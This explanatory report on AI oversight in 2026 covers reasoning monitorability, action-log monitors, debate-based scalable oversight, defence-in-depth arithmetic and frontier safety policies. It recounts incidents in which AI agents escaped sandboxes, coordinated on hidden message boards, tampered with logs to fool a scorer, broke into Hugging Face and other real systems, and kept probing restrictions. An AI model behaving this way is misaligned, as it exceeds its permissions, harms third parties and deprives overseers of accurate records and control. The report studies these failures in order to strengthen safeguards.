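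A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning, and in its tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But when testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

Other companies report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, but that Argon's reasoning remains legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies use different tests, so these results can't show whose model is easiest to monitor.

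Outsiders can't easily check, either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries instead of the raw reasoning. There are good reasons for this, since competitors could train on the full text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, along with relevant details of the model's design. METR has already seen raw reasoning from several companies' models in a pilot assessment.

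### What action logs record

A log of an agent's actions is less revealing than its reasoning, but it is harder to dispute. It can record the commands the agent ran, the files it opened, the websites it contacted and the results. As long as the agent can't alter the log, the record doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

While an agent is working, a monitor, usually another AI model, reads its log and alerts someone if it finds anything suspicious. Afterwards, investigators can search the whole log and reconstruct what happened, though too late to prevent any damage. They have more time and know the outcome, so they can recognise the importance of a step that looked innocent when the agent took it. They can also search for problems that nobody was looking for at the time, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats.

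Agents work quickly, so they can do a lot before anyone notices a problem. Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds. It will take 15 more actions if the monitor needs 30 seconds to raise an alert, 300 if a person needs ten minutes to respond, and 14,400 if someone reads the log eight hours later. A company with 5,000 such agents would collect 216 million log entries a day, so software has to do nearly all the reading.

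A monitor that reads each log entry separately can miss a theft carried out in several steps. An agent might copy a customer list, compress it an hour later and then upload it under an unremarkable filename. Each step could be part of ordinary work. To detect the connection, a monitor has to analyze a long stretch of the log together, which takes more computing power and may mean waiting for more evidence before raising an alert.

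Developers can measure how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor by running one monitor on actions alone and another on actions and reasoning. Davies and Bearman want every developer to publish the difference in performance. If it shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or monitors have got better at interpreting actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some version of this comparison, but they use different tasks and measures.

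A monitor can only catch problems in the activity it covers. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been switched on. Tests of monitoring systems have also found gaps in their coverage. A developer that quotes a detection rate should therefore also say what share of its agents' work the monitor covers.

### Helping people judge work they can't check

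Even complete records are of limited use to someone who can't understand the work. Few people can tell whether a long proof is correct or whether a large program contains a subtle security flaw, and an AI model can write such proofs and programs much faster than an expert can read them. Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge such work.

One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The hope is that a wrong answer has a weak point somewhere, and that the opposing model will find and explain it. A judge who couldn't have found a mistake on page 90 of a proof may recognise it once a model points it out.

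*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment with claims about COVID-19. People judged whether a claim was true, read the AI models' arguments and then judged again. They couldn't see the scientific articles behind the claims, so they had to rely on the arguments. For comparison, others heard from a single AI adviser, which resembles how people ordinarily use a chatbot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment that also used single advisers, in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and judged less accurately as a result.

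The results for debate are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges improved. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, which removed more than a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be due to chance. Developers would like AI to do most of the judging, but a debate that helps one AI judge may mislead another.

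Models can also cooperate, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where they work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus that the judge can check. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average, but two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges seem to struggle when both sides argue cleverly, while stronger judges can learn from the disagreement.

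*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explores whether developers could also use debate during training to help a weaker judge give a stronger model more accurate rewards. It cites research comparing debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger, which is a poor trend for a method meant to supervise systems stronger than the judge.

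### Will the tools mature in time?

Recent progress gives good reasons for hope. In little more than a year, interpretability researchers went from spending hours on a short prompt to reading rough descriptions of activations in plain English. Anthropic has used those descriptions in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some tools also work better on larger models. In one family of models, introspection adapters correctly described 37.7% of hidden behaviours in the smallest model and 77.3% in one about 23 times larger. The larger model was still tiny by frontier standards, but if the pattern continues, more capable models could be easier to audit for hidden behaviours.

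The people who build and study these tools are more guarded. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, called the Jacobian lens "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". Anthropic's outside reviewer found strong evidence that models keep intermediate ideas in a shared working memory, and called the lens a promising start at reading it, but expects it to miss some concepts and detect others that aren't there. The lens identifies only concepts that match a single word, and well-practised behaviour may not show up in it at all.

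It isn't clear that the lens always beats simpler methods. A commenter on the review tested the lens on a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a program that looked only at which words the model used. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have doubts about their own method too. The verbaliser's writing gets worse as training continues, and they think enough training would probably turn it into a private code that only the reconstructor could read. The results also depend on where in the model the activations come from. In the audit for a hidden motive, activations from just before the middle pointed to the motive, but those from two-thirds of the way through didn't.

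The harder problem is that written reasoning may become less useful over time. It is the least expensive way to look for a model's intent, but it became markedly less informative in a single generation of OpenAI's models. If companies move more of the reasoning out of words, interpretability will have to replace the information that monitors lose. At present, the best tool for reading a hidden motive directly from activations finds it in at most 15% of attempts, on a model much weaker than today's best, and is too expensive to run on everything a model writes.

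## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to strong protection?

Every safeguard described so far fails some of the time, so developers use several at once and hope that one will stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues picture the safeguards as layers with holes in different places, so that the next layer blocks a danger that gets through the first. The idea is much older than AI. Nuclear reactors, for example, have several barriers between the fuel and the public.

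The argument for defence in depth has five premises:

1. Each layer stops a large share of the dangers that reach it.
2. Every danger has to pass through all the layers.
3. All the layers are running.
4. The layers fail for different reasons, so their holes don't line up.
5. When a layer only raises an alarm, somebody acts on it in time.

If all five are true, far less danger gets through all the layers together than through any one of them. But a company that publishes a long list of safeguards has shown only that it has the layers. It is especially hard to show that they fail for different reasons, and their combined protection depends heavily on whether they do.

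### Three layers that each miss a tenth

Suppose a company protects a model with three layers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three layers together. That cause is present in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of attempts, and all of those get through. Each layer also misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and all three do so together in 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of attempts. The total is

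0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ ≈ 2.05%.

About 20 attempts in 1,000 now get through instead of one, although each layer, tested alone, is exactly as good as before.

| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |

If failures are independent, each extra layer cuts the danger to a tenth of its previous level. With the shared cause, the fourth and fifth layers add almost no protection, because no number of layers can bring the figure below 2%. The company would do better to reduce the shared cause. If it could halve that cause's share of failures, from a fifth to a tenth, three layers would let through about 1.1%.

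Layers can also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose there are three layers, nine attempts in ten are crude, and each layer misses 2% of those. The rest are skilled, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer's average miss rate is still 10%. But 0.82³ is about 0.55, so more than half of the skilled attempts get past all three layers, and about 5.5% of all attempts get through. A company that tested each layer separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 55.

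### What AI safeguards have in common

Many AI safeguards are themselves AI models. A developer may build its classifier, monitor and automated grader from the same family of models that they supervise, because it knows that family best. Models that learned from similar data may have similar blind spots, so a message that misleads the main model may also mislead its monitor.

Several safeguards can also depend on the same record. A monitor, a grader and a human investigator may all read one log of what an agent did, and an agent that altered the log could deceive all three. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to alter their logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7% of the records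 contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

The investigation had a similar weakness. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had analysed the records using one of the AI models involved in the incident. The reader accepted that this might be fine for now, but argued that the method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used "super, super unreliable". The investigators had little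 choice but to use AI, because nobody could read that much text in the time available.

The simplest shared cause of failure is a setting that turns off several safeguards at once. For eleven months, one such setting turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping for Anthropic's contractors. Even a small unprotected share of the work can account for most of the danger that gets through. Suppose a company does 99% of its AI work behind three independent layers that each miss 10%, and 1% with all three off. If dangerous activity is equally common in both parts, about 1.1% of it gets through, and nine-tenths of that comes from the unprotected 1%, so better layers around the rest would barely change the total.

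### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of defence in depth, because OpenAI has published a detailed technical report on what failed and when. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, to help decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

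The agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to each other, but they found ways to do both and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at the research organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version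 of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the cyber test and advise that the test need not stop |
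| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken over a shared internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' access |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
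| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. The security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it let the test continue. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know how important the message board was, although another team had seen agents using it in May. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online within about a day.

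A monitor prevents harm only if people act on its alerts in time. Suppose it detects 90% of dangerous incidents, but staff stop only half of those in time. Together, the monitor and staff stop 45% of incidents, far less than the 90% detection rate suggests. In one case, OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

Training could have been another layer of protection, since the agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A developer can't count on one agent's caution to make up for another's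 recklessness, because their decisions may not be independent. The agents may be copies of the same model and may be talking to each other.

### What the agents damaged, and who stopped them

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, as well as administrator-level access to a larger group of machines. They took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. The agents also used other companies' services as staging posts, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

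This was a serious intrusion but far from a catastrophe, partly because Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Unlike OpenAI's layers, Hugging Face's defences were independent of OpenAI's settings and staff. But the attack was also fading. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July.

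One company's safeguard also interfered with another's defence. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American developer. The model's cyber safeguards hampered the work, so the defenders switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A filter that can't distinguish attackers from defenders may therefore weaken the defence, contrary to the assumption behind defence in depth that an extra layer is at worst useless. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a version of Sol with fewer cyber restrictions.

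### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI's main reassurance is that its customers use models behind safeguards that were missing from the test.

| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cyber requests | Off | They would have flagged the model's high-risk answers |
| Product instructions and software around the model | Simpler versions | The product versions can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold |
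| A second model that reviews risky actions | Off | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running on these tests | The August version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Isolation from the internet | On | Agents got round it |
| Network security alerts | On | Staff saw alerts but let the tests continue or restarted them |

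These findings are good evidence that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to do the same thing, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have prevented this incident by leaving its usual safeguards on. The classifiers, for instance, would have blocked the test itself, because the test consists of hacking.

Monitoring is different, because it can be done without changing what the model does. OpenAI could have monitored its models' reasoning and still measured their full abilities. It was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests.

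The claim about monitoring still needs some caution, because it concerns the monitor OpenAI had in August, after weeks of studying this incident. For its wider review of past records, the company had improved its monitoring specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour. A monitor should do well on a case its makers have already studied. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

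Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning raised a broader objection at a briefing reported in October 2026. Chan argued that the companies often run models internally before doing much safety testing, and without internal safeguards. He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he didn't name one. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged running models in tests without their usual safeguards.

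OpenAI's defence supports this objection. Even if the safeguards on its products are effective, its most capable model was running where there were the fewest safeguards. New models also run inside the company first, when staff know least about what they can do. Customers can be somewhat reassured about the chatbot on their phone, but that is little guide to the risk from an unreleased model in a developer's data centre.

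### A second escape

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It locked away the research model, isolated its test environments more strictly and began using its own models to search for gaps. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and tests where the model is at least as capable as Sol and can use tools. Its training now also rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

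OpenAI changed its response rules too. Severe alerts now automatically page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

These measures faced a real test on 20 September, when a research model in training found another way to send messages outside its environment. *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the model had to identify the writer of a blog post, a task unrelated to hacking. When the permitted search tool didn't help, the model asked a public chatbot for clues.

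The monitoring worked well. About 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, the system raised its most serious alert, and three minutes later a person was investigating. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model kept running for another two and a half hours, five times the limit OpenAI had set for establishing that an alert was false.

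Investigators then discovered that the monitoring system had given some earlier attempts too low a severity rating. OpenAI had set up at least four layers of protection: isolation, two kinds of monitoring and an automatic shutdown. The agent got through the isolation, the system for detecting unusual network activity had excluded this training environment, and the shutdown didn't work. The remaining monitor and a person with the power to stop the run ended the incident.

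This is some evidence for defence in depth, since OpenAI noticed this escape in minutes, rather than days as in July, and has reported nothing like the damage to Hugging Face. It is also evidence that OpenAI had not fixed the problem when it resumed training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company again stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix by attacking its own system. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

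### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Three organisations were affected, the first in April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

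A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Claude was using, had left an internet connection open, so Claude did not have to force its way out. Because its instructions said it had no internet access, Claude took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. Anthropic had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the tests, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It also acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs in real time.

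The models still had their safety training, with mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. This makes Anthropic cautiously optimistic about newer models, but it warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

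Google's incident, in May, also happened during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed login details for the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it apparently took no information. Google did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that this was because Google regarded the incident as mistaken identity rather than misalignment. That may be a fair description of the model's behaviour, but the three companies had reason to want to know either way.

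OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, after someone mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Three competing developers have therefore had models reach real systems during tests by the same outside firm. An outside tester can add an independent check, but when several developers use the same one, its mistakes can cause failures at all of them.

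Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Condon describes milder cases, in which agents found keys for retrieving US education data or reposted public information from the financial regulator. Neither seems to have exposed non-public information. In a separate internal trial, a model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, where earlier models tended to stop. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI withdrew access to the model, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then reintroduced the model on a restricted basis.

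Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training. These pauses count in the companies' favour because each company gave up some development time, but they came after the incidents.

### Counting what the safeguards stop

The incidents show that isolation can fail at several leading companies, sometimes because of a capable model and sometimes because of an ordinary configuration mistake, and that companies can take a long time to notice. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Outside researchers found 18,000 messages on a public wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). There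 are probably other incidents that nobody has found or disclosed.

The incidents don't show how often safeguards fail. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only one company's cyber tests, run with the usual safeguards off. The number of disclosures also doesn't show which company is safest, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes everything will look worse than one that doesn't search.

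Successes are even harder to count. When a classifier blocks a dangerous request or an agent decides to stop, there is usually no victim and no news story. Ten known failures would mean a failure rate of 0.1% if there had been 10,000 dangerous attempts, or 2% if there had been 500. The lower rate is roughly the figure for three layers that fail independently, and the higher rate for three whose failures share a cause, so we can't tell from a list of incidents whether the protection is strong or the layers share the same weakness.

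Developers could find out more by testing their safeguards on the same attacks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 attacks against a classifier and a monitor separately, and each misses 100. If their failures are independent, about ten attacks should get past both. If a fifth of their failures have a shared cause, about 26 should. The company could publish the number that both missed without revealing which attacks worked. It would also need to publish how much of its internal work runs with either safeguard off, because outsiders could learn nothing from those 1,000 attacks about a test like the one in July.

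## What do companies' safety policies commit them to?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. A frontier developer's safety policy should settle two bigger questions before they become urgent: how dangerous a model has to be before the usual protections are no longer enough, and what the company will do then.

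Most of these policies have an "if-then" design. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability calls for more protection. It then tests its models. If one reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards ready before going further.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on a rule like this, because it requires little of companies until a model reaches the threshold. A company may also find it easier to promise an expensive safeguard years ahead than when it has a finished model to sell. But the threshold may be too vague to apply, the tests may miss the ability, or the company may rewrite the rule as its models approach the threshold.

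Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI.

### Three policies compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Some of the table's entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices.

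| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels added in some areas in April 2026 |
| Required action | A list of company measures for each threshold, with no general duty to halt | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
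| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Executives. The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear who could halt a release without them |
| If a rival moves first | Promises to delay only in two special situations | May "adjust" its requirements | Has weakened its pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute |
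| Changing the policy | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes them | The company revises it | The company revises it |

Anthropic's list of thresholds doesn't include one for hacking. The company used to keep cyber operations under "active assessment", but the February 2026 version of its policy dropped them without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the company held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, so a policy's thresholds don't cover everything that might lead a company to withhold a model.

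Executives make the final decision in most cases at all three companies. The Decoder explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient but only makes recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the group. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must also approve going ahead if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway.

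A safety policy is most likely to be inconvenient when a rival is about to release a model. In 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risk, and it must then match their protections. In a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic doesn't promise a delay, though it says it would strongly consider one. Close races are usual, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

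No company has promised to slow or pause frontier development before others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

The power to amend a policy matters as much as the thresholds in it. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the four and a half months after February 2026, and in May it redefined the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set that threshold at a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic raised the capability required, so that the model must be able to replace the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to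 recruit, but lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, but it can make them without anyone else's consent.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. If the company couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

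The commitment always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the exception was in a footnote.

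Anthropic also changed the protections themselves. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of protections for Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring that level to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. It argued that the main danger from novices came from a widely shared jailbreak rather than from stolen weights. That may have been right, but Anthropic still changed the standard when it had to meet it.

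Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections in the first group and moved stronger ones to the second, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. It said it could not commit to following the second group's recommendations on its own.

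In return, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Risk Reports must also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

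### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast development proceeds, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An example with invented figures shows how much riskier other developers would have to become for the argument to hold. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%. It would return to 9.6% if the risk from each of the other four rose by about a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%. If the developer that stopped had posed only a 1% risk, an increase of about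 an eighth in each of the others' risks would cancel the benefit.

So the argument depends on how much a careful company restrains its rivals, for example by developing safeguards that they copy. Nobody knows how large this effect is. The argument is much stronger against leaving the race for good than against a delay of a few weeks, which would hardly end a company's safety research.

The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

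Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. According to Williams and Freund, some people complained that Anthropic had made the pause sound more binding than it was, and the company had not corrected them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a "moving goalpost" and said that such retreats had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic's example can't be the only reason, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals almost a year before Anthropic released Version 3.0.

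Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause, and they argue that honesty about this is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They value the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while admitting to high risk in a report probably won't. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

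It is slightly too strong to say that Anthropic broke a promise, since the policy had an exception and Anthropic withdrew the commitment before refusing to honour it. But the people who had relied on that commitment for reassurance can no longer do so.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The change made a practical difference within nine months, when Anthropic reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company had redefined this threshold repeatedly.

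| Version | Threshold | What reaching it required |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Higher level: a model can dramatically accelerate progress | Specified safeguards and, at the lower level, a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Measures from the company's own plan |
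| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles | Measures from the company's own plan |

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year brings that much. This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

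The company must observe or expect this pace, automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic specified in July that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI. This part of the threshold would therefore not apply if ordinary sources of progress ran out and AI made up the difference. This exclusion makes sense for detecting a runaway acceleration, but people could also stop understanding the research while progress stayed steady.

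On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic said it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

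The policy required Anthropic to do safety work but not to stop. The company had to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and assess alignment systematically. It also had to attack its own filters more effectively than its bug bounty participants did, and write Risk Reports on all this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

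Anthropic had made progress on some of these measures, including its automated attacker and its prototype for working under extreme security. But the same policy recommends much more for the industry at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse them. Anthropic isn't obliged to make that argument, and its current security standard excludes attacks by states.

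Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place, pause, or use its exception. It might also have been slower to declare that it had reached the threshold. The November disclosure is therefore some evidence for the company's claim that a weaker obligation makes honesty easier, though part of the reason is that honesty now has less serious consequences for it.

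### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's policy is more demanding at its highest level, Critical. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can break into well-defended systems without human help.

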